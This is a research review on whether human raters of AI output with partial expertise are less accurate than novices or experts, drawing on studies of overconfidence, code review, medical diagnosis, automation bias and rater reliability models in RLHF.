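The other often-cited work is a 2023 study by Lackner and colleagues on public knowledge of science. *With little knowledge comes great confidence* (2023), a press release from LIP, the Portuguese research institute that led the study, reports that overconfidence was highest among people with a middling knowledge of science. The researchers used four large surveys from Europe and the United States, covering 30 years.

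The surveys asked people whether statements were true or false and let them answer "don't know", but didn't ask how confident they were. Lackner and colleagues measured overconfidence by the ratio of wrong answers to "don't know" answers, reasoning that people who give a wrong answer believe they know something they don't. Suppose two people each get 6 out of 13 statements right. One gets one wrong and answers "don't know" to six, while the other gets six wrong and answers "don't know" to one. Their knowledge scores are equal, but the second person scores far higher on overconfidence.

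An earlier version of the work gives more detail. Francisco, Lackner and Gonçalves-Sá (2019), in *A little knowledge is a dangerous thing*, analysed 84,469 interviews from 34 countries between 1989 and 2005. If $k$ is the share of statements a person got right and $c$ is confidence, they found roughly

$$c \approx -k^2 + 2k + 0.1$$

The natural reading is that $c$ is the share of statements a person was willing to answer at all. On that reading, people who got a quarter of the statements right answered about 54% of them, which means they got about 29% wrong. People who got half right answered about 85% and got 35% wrong. (The formula is only a rough fit, and gives more than 100% for people with high scores.)

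The middle group therefore gave more wrong answers, which fits the idea that novices abstain and partially expert people don't. But the middle group also gave many more right answers. Of the answers people gave, about 47% were right in the lower group and 59% in the middle group. Some of that rise is automatic because the researchers sorted people by how many answers they got right, so these surveys could never show accuracy falling in the middle group.

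Guessing may also explain part of the overconfidence peak in the middle of the knowledge scale. All 13 questions had two possible answers, so someone who knew nothing and guessed every time would get six or seven right, landing in the middle of the scale with the highest possible overconfidence. Someone equally ignorant who always answered "don't know" would land at the bottom with none. In Nautilus' *A Little Bit of Science Knowledge Is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), the study's coordinator notes that men are more likely than women to never answer "don't know", which suggests that answering habits affect the measure.

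The researchers checked their result with a new survey and two direct measures of confidence, and again found that confidence grew faster than knowledge. So guessing probably isn't the whole explanation. They caution that their measure may not apply to subjects other than science, and that the study doesn't show what causes what.

A more recent study goes against the idea that people with some knowledge feel especially sure of their mistakes. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) gave 537 British adults 30 true-or-false statements, mostly about viruses and vaccines, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. People who knew more were more confident overall, but mainly when they were right. When they were wrong, their confidence was rather low and about the same at every level of knowledge.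 However, McIntosh and colleagues fitted straight lines to these results, so they could have missed a modest peak in confidence in wrong answers among people with middling knowledge.

They also explain why subtracting people's test scores from their confidence can mislead. In an earlier study, 2,043 hospital visitors rated their own knowledge of Covid at about 7 out of 10, whatever they scored on a quiz. The lowest quarter scored about 35% and the highest about 55%, so subtraction made the lowest quarter look the most overconfident. This criticism also applies to Hong and colleagues' measure, but their finding that students asked for less information doesn't depend on that measure.

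Studies of medical trainees don't consistently show overconfidence peaking in the middle of training either. *Knowledge, Confidence and Preparedness for Brain Death Determination*, a survey of 206 anaesthesiology residents, found that they answered 81% of questions correctly but were confident in only 64% of their answers. They were underconfident on average, yet half were confident in at least one wrong answer. In *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, people at every stage of training were overconfident, and medical students were worse at judging their own accuracy than more advanced groups.

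Together, these studies make it plausible that a little experience can make people overconfident, at least for a while, but they don't show that it makes people less accurate.

### How many misleading items it takes

Whether half-learned rules make a rater worse overall depends on how often the rules mislead. A simple model with invented numbers makes this easier to see. Suppose a novice is right 50% of the time on everything. A partially expert rater is right on 90% of ordinary items but only 10% of misleading ones, and an expert is right on 95% and 85%. If $m$ is the share of misleading items, the partially expert rater's accuracy is

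$$0.9(1-m) + 0.1m = 0.9 - 0.8m$$

| Share of misleading items | Novice | Partially expert | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 20% | 50% | 74% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 26% | 87% |

The partially expert rater does worse than the novice overall only when more than half the items are misleading. That share seems high for ordinary work, since teachers would have little reason to keep teaching a rule that failed so often.

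The total number of errors doesn't show which items they are on. In 1,000 ratings, 200 of them on misleading items, the novice makes 500 errors and the partially expert rater makes 260. But 180 of those 260 are on the misleading items, where the novice makes only 100. Replacing the novice with the partially expert rater would therefore avoid 320 errors on ordinary items and add 80 on misleading ones. This could do more harm than good if the ordinary items are about spelling and the misleading ones are about drug doses.

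A novice who skips every question makes no errors but also produces no useful ratings, while the partially expert rater produces 740 correct ones. The company would be better off with no ratings only if a wrong rating did nearly three times as much harm as a correct one does good. On the misleading items alone, however, the partially expert rater gives 20 correct ratings and 180 wrong ones, and the company would almost certainly do better without those ratings.

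The 50% threshold depends on the invented numbers. If novices could use common sense to rate 60% of both ordinary and misleading items correctly, the partially expert rater would fall behind once more than 37.5% of items were misleading. If novices were still right 50% of the time but the partially expert rater was right on only 70% of ordinary items, the threshold would be 33%. None of the experiments above measured how often real raters meet misleading items, or how badly they do on them.

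The mix of questions also depends on what a company sends to its raters. Suppose programs can check 80% of the ordinary items but none of the misleading ones, and the company sends raters only the rest. Of the original 1,000 items, 160 ordinary and 200 misleading ones remain. The partially expert rater now gets 46% right, slightly worse than a novice who guesses, even though both raters are as accurate on each type of item as before.

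## The case that more knowledge helps at every level

The opposite view is that each step in training makes a rater better. Most of what people learn about a subject is true, and it gives them more ways to notice that an answer is wrong. A half-learned rule will sometimes mislead them, but on this view it helps far more often. Researchers could test this by giving people with different amounts of knowledge the same AI output and counting the errors they find.

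### Programmers checking an AI agent's code

The most direct test so far comes from programming. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six small Python tasks with an AI coding agent, such as working out how much each member of a club owed. The agent wrote the code, and the participants decided when it was good enough to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the last two, it had a "silent defect" that the check missed. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the check didn't prove the code correct.

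In the billing task, for example, the code should have subtracted refunds from each member's total, but it ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total would not be zero. To catch the defect that way, participants had to realize that refunds might be handled wrongly, test them, and understand the result.

Overall, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects. They had rated their own Python skills beforehand, and the results rose with skill.

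| Self-rated level | People | Silent defects resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner (reads and writes simple scripts) | 6 | 16.7% |
| Intermediate (comfortable with functions and common libraries) | 23 | 39.1% |
| Advanced (writes complex programs comfortably) | 7 | 57.1% |

The rank correlation between skill and defects resolved was 0.34, and a correlation that strong would appear about 4% of the time if there were no link. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so knowing Python seems to have mattered more than knowing the tool.

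The groups at either end are very small. Each person faced two silent defects, so the beginners' 16.7% is about two successes in twelve attempts. Three more successes would have put them ahead of the intermediates. A rough 95% confidence interval for the beginners runs from 5% to 45%, which includes the intermediates' result. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Three quarters of the people who faced the billing defect resolved it, but only one in twelve resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. If several beginners got the harder defects, that could explain part of the gap. The study is therefore decent evidence of an upward trend across the whole range, but much weaker evidence that each step helps.

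Self-ratings are also an imprecise measure of expertise. Sanchez and Dunning found that people can become very confident after a little practice, so some of the 23 intermediates may have been beginners who overrated themselves. That would have lowered the middle group's performance and made a dip more likely, but no dip appeared.

A bigger problem is that the study included no novices. Everyone had to know basic Python, which a practice task confirmed, so even the beginners were partially expert in the sense used here for raters. The scoring would also have hidden raters doing worse than novices, because someone who can't read code and simply hands it over resolves no defects, which is the lowest possible score. The endocarditis experiment had the same limitation, although diagnostic accuracy rose with expertise there too.

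In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) used a task closer to rating. They showed 86 programmers short Python functions, each with an AI-written "assertion", a line of code stating something that should be true of the function's result, and asked whether each assertion was correct. Someone guessing would be right half the time. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. The researchers found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

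This flat result comes from a larger sample and counts against the idea that more knowledge always helps. One possible reason for the difference is that people in the agent study could run the code on their own examples, and spent almost 11 minutes on the silent-defect tasks in which they recognised the problem. In the assertion study, people answered a survey and took about two minutes per question. Extra knowledge may help more when people have the time and tools to use it.

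Some assertions also fooled nearly everyone. One function was meant to return the items that two lists have in common. When the assertion about it was correct, 92% of programmers accepted it, but when it was incorrect, only 10% noticed. This is an extreme case, because Kaufman and Murali chose the function for having the widest gap in accuracy between versions of the 26 they used, and only a dozen or so people judged each version. It does show that trained people can do far worse than guessing on a particular item, but not whether their training caused the error, because nobody without training took part.

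### Accuracy by level in other professions

Studies of other professions have compared more levels of training, mostly without AI. *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge* (Norman, Brooks and colleagues, 1988) tested 18 doctors on 100 slides of common skin conditions. *Eye tracking in Educational Science* (Jarodzka, Holmqvist and Gruber, 2017) describes experiments on pathologists and air traffic controllers. *Expertise in Clinical Psychology* (Vollmer, Spada and colleagues, 2013) asked 85 psychology students and therapists to diagnose patients from written descriptions. *A systematic review of eye-tracking technology in electrocardiogram interpretation research* includes a study that compared hospital residents from three training years with experts at reading heart traces.

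| Task | Measure | Results, from lowest level to highest | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin slides | Errors | 44%, 33%, 14.5% | Steady improvement |
| Heart traces | Correct | 73.3%, 77.8%, 84.4%, 93.3% | Steady improvement |
| Ordering aircraft for landing | Performance score | 3.82, 4.30, 4.63 | Steady improvement |
| Pathology slides | Correct | 38%, 87%, 85% | Plateau |
| Patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder | Diagnosis score, 0 to 1 | 0.36, 0.59, 0.61, 0.68, 0.69 | Rise, then plateau |
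| Patient with social phobia | Diagnosis score, 0 to 1 | 0.51, 0.75, 0.76, 0.80, 0.68 | Rise, then lower at the top |

None of these is a dip in accuracy, because no middle group did worse than the groups on both sides of it. On the pathology slides, the intermediates beat the experts by two percentage points, which is an average of a fifth of a slide per person, with ten slides each.

The experts did approach those slides differently, though. Everyone saw each slide for two seconds. The experts inspected the most relevant area and then checked the rest for other problems, while the intermediates kept studying the relevant area and considered many possible diagnoses. In a later experiment with a digital microscope, experts took 86 seconds to reach a decision, intermediates 110 and novices 152. Groups with equal accuracy may therefore differ in speed, which matters to a company that pays by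 the hour.

The skin-slide experiment also bears on whether half-learned rules cause errors. A dermatologist had picked two typical and three atypical slides for each condition. General practitioners, the middle group, know the textbook signs of common skin conditions but see far fewer cases than dermatologists. If they relied too heavily on those signs, a larger share of their errors should have been on atypical slides. After correcting for the larger number of atypical slides, Norman and colleagues found that typical slides accounted for 40% of first-year residents' errors, 42% of general practitioners' and 40% of dermatologists'. Training reduced errors on both kinds of slide by about the same proportion.

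This is good evidence against the simplest version of the half-learned-rules argument, but it doesn't refute it. An atypical slide may only lack the usual signs, rather than having signs that point to the wrong answer as a misleading item does. The experiment also had only six doctors per level, and even those at the lowest level were already qualified.

In every group, wrong answers took longer than correct ones. General practitioners averaged 15.3 seconds on their wrong answers, longer than the residents' 12.2. The slower wrong answers suggest that the doctors sensed some difficulty, which doesn't fit well with the idea that partially trained people apply a rule and move on.

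In a follow-up, general practitioners diagnosed a mix of new slides and slides they had seen once, at least four weeks earlier. They got 31% of the typical slides wrong if they had seen them before and 46% if they were new. For atypical slides, the error rates were 48% and 60%. A single earlier look at a case seems to help, even when the case is atypical.

The psychology results are more mixed. On social phobia, therapists with at least ten years' experience scored lower than the trainees one level below them. These therapists had trained before German law required a full postgraduate programme, so they may have learned less to begin with, rather than forgetting it or getting worse through practice. The trainees also scored best on clinical knowledge, answering 83% of multiple-choice questions correctly compared with the therapists' 68%. This is a reason for companies choosing raters not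 to use years of practice as a measure of expertise.

Vollmer and colleagues also cite a study by Witteman and van den Bercken in which novices, intermediates and experienced psychotherapists diagnosed patients from case descriptions. The intermediates did worse than both other groups, and the experienced therapists were not significantly more accurate than the novices. This is the clearest counterexample to the view that more knowledge helps at every level, and it concerns accuracy rather than recall. It is hard to reconcile with the five-level study, in which second-level students diagnosed both patients better than first-level students did. The two studies may have used different kinds of patient or defined the levels differently. Since experience brought so little benefit in Witteman and van den Bercken's study, clinical training in general may also be of little help with the kind of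 cases they used.

Ravesloot, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2017), in *Predictors of Knowledge and Image Interpretation Skill Development in Radiology Residents*, analysed the scores of 577 residents on tests they took twice a year over five years. Scores on questions about images rose quickly at first and levelled off in the third and fourth years of training. They did not generally fall among senior residents, in contrast to the old finding that senior residents diagnosed X-rays less accurately than junior ones.

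This makes a large and lasting setback unlikely, at least on test questions. A brief one could still have gone undetected, because the researchers fitted a smooth growth curve to everyone's scores, and dips that came at different times for different residents would largely average out. The gaps between training hospitals were also large, at up to 23 percentage points. In a small study that drew its junior residents from one hospital and its seniors from another, such a gap could easily look like an effect of experience.

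### When an AI suggests the wrong answer

Some radiology experiments are closer to what raters do, because people with different levels of expertise had to judge wrong suggestions from an AI system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

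When the suggestion was correct, readers at all three levels of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. The wrong suggestions were somewhat like misleading items, except that the wrong idea came from the supposed AI rather than the readers' training. Moderate experience did not make readers easier to mislead, although their small advantage over the least experienced could be due to chance.

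Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, found a similar pattern with real software that looks for aneurysms, weak bulges in the arteries of the brain. Nine radiologists, three at each level of experience, read 20 scans with and without the software. Where the software wrongly reported an aneurysm, the least experienced readers were certain there was none in 63% of their ratings without the software, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for the middle group and stayed at 63% for the most experienced.

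In the same experiment, whether a dip appears depends on which errors researchers count. The figures below are for readings without AI help.

| Experience | Patients with an aneurysm correctly identified | Patients without one correctly cleared | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 69% | 81% | 75% |
| Moderate | 97% | 70% | 83.5% |
| Most | 97% | 88% | 92.5% |

The middle group raised more false alarms than the other two, so its result dips in the second column. But it also missed far fewer aneurysms than the least experienced group, and the average rises at each level. With three readers per level, a few readings could have produced that dip. Still, moderately trained people might well become more suspicious before they get better at telling real problems from false ones. A company that measures only how often its raters catch bad answers could overlook a growing tendency to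 reject good ones.

### Students, a senior linguist and three language models

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues, 2026) compared partially trained people with AI models on the same labelling task. Over a semester, 24 undergraduates learned a theory of evaluative language and used it to label sentences from TED talks as expressing an emotion, judging a person's behaviour or assessing a thing. A senior researcher's labels for 440 of the sentences served as the correct answers. Three language models, Qwen, Llama and Mistral, then labelled sentences following written instructions.

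The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Agreement with the senior researcher | Emotion | Behaviour | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The models did better than the students in every category, though neither group did well. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the students because their scores measure agreement among three people: the senior researcher and the two students who labelled the same text. Disagreement between the two students lowers the score even if one of them matched the researcher perfectly. None of the students was a native English speaker, and some were probably tired or uninterested.

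One of the students' mistakes does look like a half-learned rule. A speaker said, "I think it's been a weird 100 years." One student labelled this as a judgment of behaviour, probably because people often use "weird" to judge others. The other student correctly labelled it as an assessment of a thing, since the speaker was describing a period of time. In talks about entertainment, the students agreed with each other unusually well about which sentences were evaluative at all, but agreed poorly with the senior researcher. Agreement between partially trained raters is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

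None of this shows whether a semester of training made the students better or worse, because no untrained students labelled the same sentences. The language models can't serve as a novice comparison group, because they were trained on an enormous amount of text, probably including some linguistics.

### The missing middle group

Most studies of people who rate AI output compare only two groups, such as novices and experts. These studies can't show whether accuracy rises steadily with expertise or dips among raters with partial expertise.

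In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated AI answers to 30 medical questions that people had posted online. The researchers decided in advance to exclude medical students "to avoid ambiguity between expert and non-expert status". That made sense for comparing doctors' views with the public's, but it left out the partial experts whose ratings are in dispute. Even with students, the study could not have compared their accuracy with that of laypeople, because the laypeople rated trustworthiness and ease of understanding, while the physicians rated accuracy and potential harm.

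*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compares near-experts with deeper experts as raters of research reports, but it does not include novices. The sandwiching experiments put everyone below expert level into one group, so they do not separate novices from partial experts.

### What a decisive study would need

To find out whether partially expert raters do worse than novices, researchers would need to compare at least three levels of expertise, including true novices. They should measure expertise with a knowledge test separate from the questions people rate. More than three levels would be better, because accuracy might fall only during the first few months of training and then recover. Averaging first-year and final-year students together in one middle group would hide that drop.

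The questions need verified answers, and raters should choose between a right answer and a wrong one, so that partial experts have room to score below novices. The questions should also come from ordinary rating work, because researchers could produce a dip in partial experts' accuracy by choosing mostly misleading items, or hide one by leaving those items out. Scoring ordinary and misleading items separately would show where any loss of accuracy comes from.

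The number of raters needed depends on the size of the dip. A standard approximation for comparing the average scores of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of raters at each level, $d$ is the difference in accuracy between the levels and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of individual raters' scores. Suppose novices are right 60% of the time and partially expert raters 52%, so $d$ is 0.08. If each rater judges 20 questions and raters at the same level differ moderately in skill, $\sigma^2$ might be about 0.022. The study would then need 54 raters per level. For a dip of 20 percentage points, nine would do. Most of the studies above had fewer than that at one or more levels, so they could have missed even a fairly large dip.

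Finally, researchers need a statistical test for a fall followed by a rise. A common shortcut is to fit a quadratic curve, the simplest kind that can bend, and report a dip if the curve is U-shaped. This method can show a dip where there is none, for example when raters at the four lowest of five knowledge levels all guess and only those at the top know the subject.

| Knowledge level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
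|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Fitted quadratic curve | 53% | 44% | 47% | 60% | 85% |

Actual accuracy never falls as knowledge increases, but the fitted curve drops by nine points between the first two levels because it has to bend downwards to fit the sharp rise at the end. A better test is to fit one straight line to the less knowledgeable raters and another to the more knowledgeable ones, and conclude there is a dip only if the first line clearly falls and the second clearly rises. With three groups, the middle one has to be significantly less accurate than both the novices and the experts for there to be a dip.

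## The case that a rater's fit to the question matters more than level

Suppose two people are available to compare answers about a patient's heart failure. One is halfway through specialist training in cardiology, and the other has been a neurologist for twenty years. Both are partial experts on this question, but they know different things, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to make the same mistakes.

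The two views so far treat expertise as a single scale and disagree about whether accuracy ever falls as expertise rises. A third view rejects the single scale and holds that accuracy depends mostly on how well a rater's knowledge fits the particular question. On this view, the label "partially expert" mixes trainees in the right field with full experts from a neighbouring one. If so, a study might find a dip or a steady rise depending on which of these people were in its middle group.

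### Doctors outside their own specialty

The oldest support for this view comes from studies in the 1970s. Schmidt and Mamede recount that in these studies, a person's diagnostic performance on one case did not predict their performance on another. *Clinical Reasoning* calls this the most reproducible result in the field and adds that people perform inconsistently even on cases with the same diagnosis. That inconsistency also counts against this view, because if performance varies so much within one disease, matching raters to a field may not help much.

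Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2000), in *Knowledge encapsulation and the intermediate effect*, gave two heart cases and two lung cases to neurologists and to second- and sixth-year medical students. Although the cases were outside their specialty, the neurologists diagnosed them faster and more accurately than both groups of students. The students had presumably studied hearts and lungs more recently, so general clinical experience seems to have carried over. This supports the claim that "partially expert" covers people who perform differently, but counts against the claim that fit matters more than level.

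A later experiment compared specialists with different degrees of fit. In *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts*, Rikers, Winkel and colleagues (2003) gave two heart cases to cardiologists, pulmonologists (lung specialists) and advanced medical students. They presented each case in four parts, such as the patient's history and the laboratory data. The two kinds of specialist differed mainly in how quickly and accurately they processed the parts, although the researchers had expected the pulmonologists and students to concentrate on different parts than the cardiologists did. Fit therefore matters among fully trained doctors. But neither experiment included trainee cardiologists, so we don't know whether one would judge the heart-failure answers better than the neurologist would.

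Specialists outside their field may also err predictably, toward explanations from their own field. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 certified specialists from four branches of internal medicine worked through four cases each. They thought of more diagnoses within their own branch than outside it, and gave those diagnoses higher probabilities. A cardiologist comparing two explanations of a patient's breathlessness might likewise favour the cardiac one. This habit may be reasonable in a clinic, since patients who reach a cardiologist are more likely to have heart disease, but nobody has filtered a rater's questions that way.

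*The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, in the Medical Journal of Australia, cites evidence that specialists working outside their area diagnose less efficiently and provide lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjusting for how ill the patients were. A company that always ranked specialists above generalists would rank these two groups in the wrong order.

### Different levels on the same disease

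A doctor can also be more expert on one kind of question about a disease than on another. In *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task*, Devantier, Minda and colleagues (2009) described a patient with diabetes and asked which of two other patients belonged with the first. One resembled the first patient on the surface, for instance in age and sex, and the other had a deeper similarity. For example, a blind patient and a patient with severe arthritis look quite different, but neither can safely inject insulin at home. The deeper similarity concerned how to manage the patient in five of the ten items and diagnosis in the other five.

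| Deeper match chosen | Management | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students (15) | 28% | 32% |
| Residents (8) | 60% | 43% |
| Diabetes specialists (11) | 58% | 55% |

The residents did as well as the specialists on management. On diagnosis they fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. The difference between the residents' management and diagnosis scores was only just significant and is based on eight people. Devantier and colleagues add that the diagnostic items may simply have required more expert knowledge.

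The students chose the deeper match much less than half the time, so they did worse than someone tossing a coin. Obvious similarities can apparently mislead people with little training, much as half-learned rules can mislead people with more. If that also happens to complete novices, it is too generous to assume that they guess. (Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers, though, so a student who grouped patients by age had not strictly made a mistake.)

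### Near-experts and deep experts rating AI reports

*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, by Hwang, Naik and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, provides the closest test with AI output. Almost the same people served as both near-experts and deep experts, so their fit to the questions varied while their general level stayed about the same.

The raters were five freelancers, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. They judged long reports that AI systems had written to answer computer science questions, citing published papers. For the near-expert part, the four raters who were computer scientists sorted existing questions into those within, near or outside their area. The researchers discarded the questions outside a rater's area and gave each rater five of the rest, from within their area where possible. For the deep-expert part, all five raters wrote five questions each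 on topics they knew very well, ideally from their own research.

Each question came with reports from three AI systems, which took about 90 minutes to judge. Comparing the reports in pairs gave three comparisons per question, for a total of 60 in the near-expert part and 75 in the deep-expert part. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the same reports on four qualities. Hwang and colleagues then calculated how often the rater and the AI judge favoured the same report in a pair or both rated the pair a tie.

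| Agreement with the AI judge | Near-expert | Deep expert |
|---|---|---|
| Answer relevance: do the paragraphs address the question? | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Answer recall: does the report cover the necessary points? | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Citation precision: do the citations support the claims? | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall: do the citations fully support each claim? | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Average of the four scores | 66.7% | 58.7% |

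Agreement rose by 11 percentage points on relevance and fell by 10 on citation recall. Hwang and colleagues suggest that deep experts know the literature better and so expect more support for a claim. On the average score, the AI judge agreed more with near-experts. The rank correlation between its scores and the experts' was also higher for near-experts on every quality, even relevance (0.26 compared with 0.23). The researchers conclude that an AI judge can stand in for a near-expert but not yet for a deep expert. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is far behind the models of late 2026, so newer judges may do better.

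These differences could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in relevance runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 28, and even that is too narrow because it treats the three pairs from each question as independent. The two parts also used different questions, and the researchers had to replace one of the AI systems, Elicit, in the deep-expert part. Elicit's reports had caused much of the disagreement between people and the AI judge earlier in the study, so removing them should have raised agreement. Overall agreement fell instead, which makes the drop in agreement slightly more convincing.

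In a follow-up, the raters reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance. They could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. They kept their own answer 15–17% of the time, both as near-experts and as deep experts. They switched significantly more often as near-experts and called the difference subjective more often as deep experts. A near-expert might switch because the AI judge is right or because they can't tell that it is wrong. The follow-up had no verified answers to distinguish these explanations.

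### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose an AI judge picks the better report in 70 pairs out of 100. A rater who makes the same 30 mistakes agrees with it every time, while a rater who is always right agrees only 70 times. Near-experts might agree more with an AI judge because they share its mistakes. The deep experts might also have held unusual standards for questions they had written themselves.

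High agreement with experts is hard to interpret too. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) measured how well two AI judges agreed with a panel of experts, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.59 and 0.55 with the experts, but the experts scored only 0.48 with one another. The paper attributes this partly to disagreement among the experts and does not conclude that the judges were better.

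Low agreement also doesn't have to mean that someone is wrong. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts rated AI responses after a 90-minute session to align their standards. When scoring how responses handled boundaries, one expert gave 92% of them a 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. They disagreed about what an AI must disclaim. Both were already working in their own field, so a better fit to the question would not have made them agree.

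The largest dataset offers little support for matching raters by specialty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians of whether AI answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and judging within their own specialty made no detectable difference. But Borgohain and Mariathas could only roughly infer each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had judged most often, and they warn that the test could have missed a real effect.

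They also found that differences in how lenient the physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgments. About 82% remained unexplained after they accounted for the physician and the criterion. Any effect of fit would be part of that 82%, along with physicians' inconsistency and many other features of the individual cases.

### One reliability number for each rater

The standard Bradley–Terry model treats all raters as equally reliable. A common extension gives each rater a reliability number, $\beta$:

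$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta(r_A-r_B))}$$

A rater with a $\beta$ of 0 guesses, and a rater with a higher $\beta$ chooses the higher-scoring answer more consistently. But each rater has the same $\beta$ on every topic.

Suppose a cardiologist has a true $\beta$ of 2 on heart questions and 0 on tax questions, and the correct answer always scores one point more than the wrong one. The cardiologist then picks the correct answer on 88% of heart questions and 50% of tax questions. If half the questions are on each topic, the average is 69%, and the single $\beta$ that fits best is about 0.8. With that $\beta$, the formula treats every choice as evidence at odds of about 2.2 to 1. The odds should be 7.4 to 1 for heart questions and 1 to 1, which is no evidence at all, for tax questions. As a result, the reward model learns too little from the cardiologist's ratings on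 heart questions and too much from the guesses on tax questions.

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) simulated four raters, each reliable on different comparisons, who gave feedback to one program learning to balance a pole and another learning to make a figure walk. When each comparison went to the rater most reliable on it instead of a random rater, the average score rose from 396 to 756 on balancing and from 259 to 890 on walking. The walking result is stronger evidence because the balancing scores varied widely between runs. In both tasks, though, the training method used each rater's true reliability, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge isn't possible with real people.

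Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let a rater's $\beta$ vary by topic and estimate it from past ratings. They tested this on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, after sorting the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They used the resulting reward models to pick the best of several answers. The picked answers had an average human score of 69.7 when the method chose both raters and questions, 69.3 when it chose only the raters, and 68.7 when both were chosen at random. These gains are small, and the experiment doesn't show how much letting $\beta$ vary by topic adds, because none of the rival methods used a single $\beta$ for each rater.

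Even a separate $\beta$ for each topic can't represent a rater who follows a bad rule. Liu and colleagues define $\beta$ as zero or more, so the worst rater their model allows is one who guesses at random. With the same one-point difference in scores, a rater who is right on only 10% of misleading items would need a $\beta$ of about −2.2 on those items. If the misleading items are scattered through a topic, a single $\beta$ for that topic will also average them with the ordinary ones.

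### What raters believe about the model

Raters who know the subject equally well may still prefer different outputs because they have different beliefs about what the model can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. The car drove legally in both, but in one it drove faster, which would be dangerous if it made a mistake. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third watched neither.

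People who had seen the crash preferred the safer driving significantly more than people who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the less cautious one. People who had watched neither video did not differ significantly from either group. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, so it may not describe hesitant raters.

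Raters can prefer different routes without being mistaken about driving, because a short route along a cliff is better only for a car that can reliably stay on the road. The best choice depends on how well the car will drive after training. Something similar could happen with written answers. A pharmacist who trusts the model's arithmetic may prefer an answer that calculates a dose, while an equally knowledgeable pharmacist who doesn't may prefer one that tells the patient to ask a doctor. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations.

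### Why a company might still hire by level

People who defend levels can accept much of this and reply that level is easier to observe than fit. A company can check a medical licence in minutes. Measuring a rater's accuracy on one topic to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 questions with known answers, if the rater is right about 80% of the time. Covering 22 topics would take roughly 1,350 questions per rater.

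Estimating reliability without known answers is difficult even when each rater's reliability is a single number. *REALM* (2026) describes a method for doing this, which the researchers tested on artificial annotators whose reliability they had set. The method always ranked the annotators correctly, but on a task with two options, the same number raters have when they choose between two answers, it gave a score of 0.28 to an annotator whose true reliability was 0.9.

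People's ratings of their own expertise can also be inaccurate. In one case study in *Dynamic Agentic AI Expert Profiler System Architecture for Multidomain Intelligence Modeling* (2026), no participant claimed to be a novice, and some rated themselves too high while others rated themselves too cautiously. Published studies don't solve this problem. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how language researchers describe their annotators, uses a "medium" expertise category that includes both students in a related field and people who merely report relevant experience.

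The reply is a strong argument against matching raters to narrow topics, but a weaker one against matching them to broad fields. A company that checks a doctor's qualifications can usually learn the doctor's specialty at the same time. Hwang and colleagues' raters also sorted questions by their own area, which takes far less work than testing raters on each topic.

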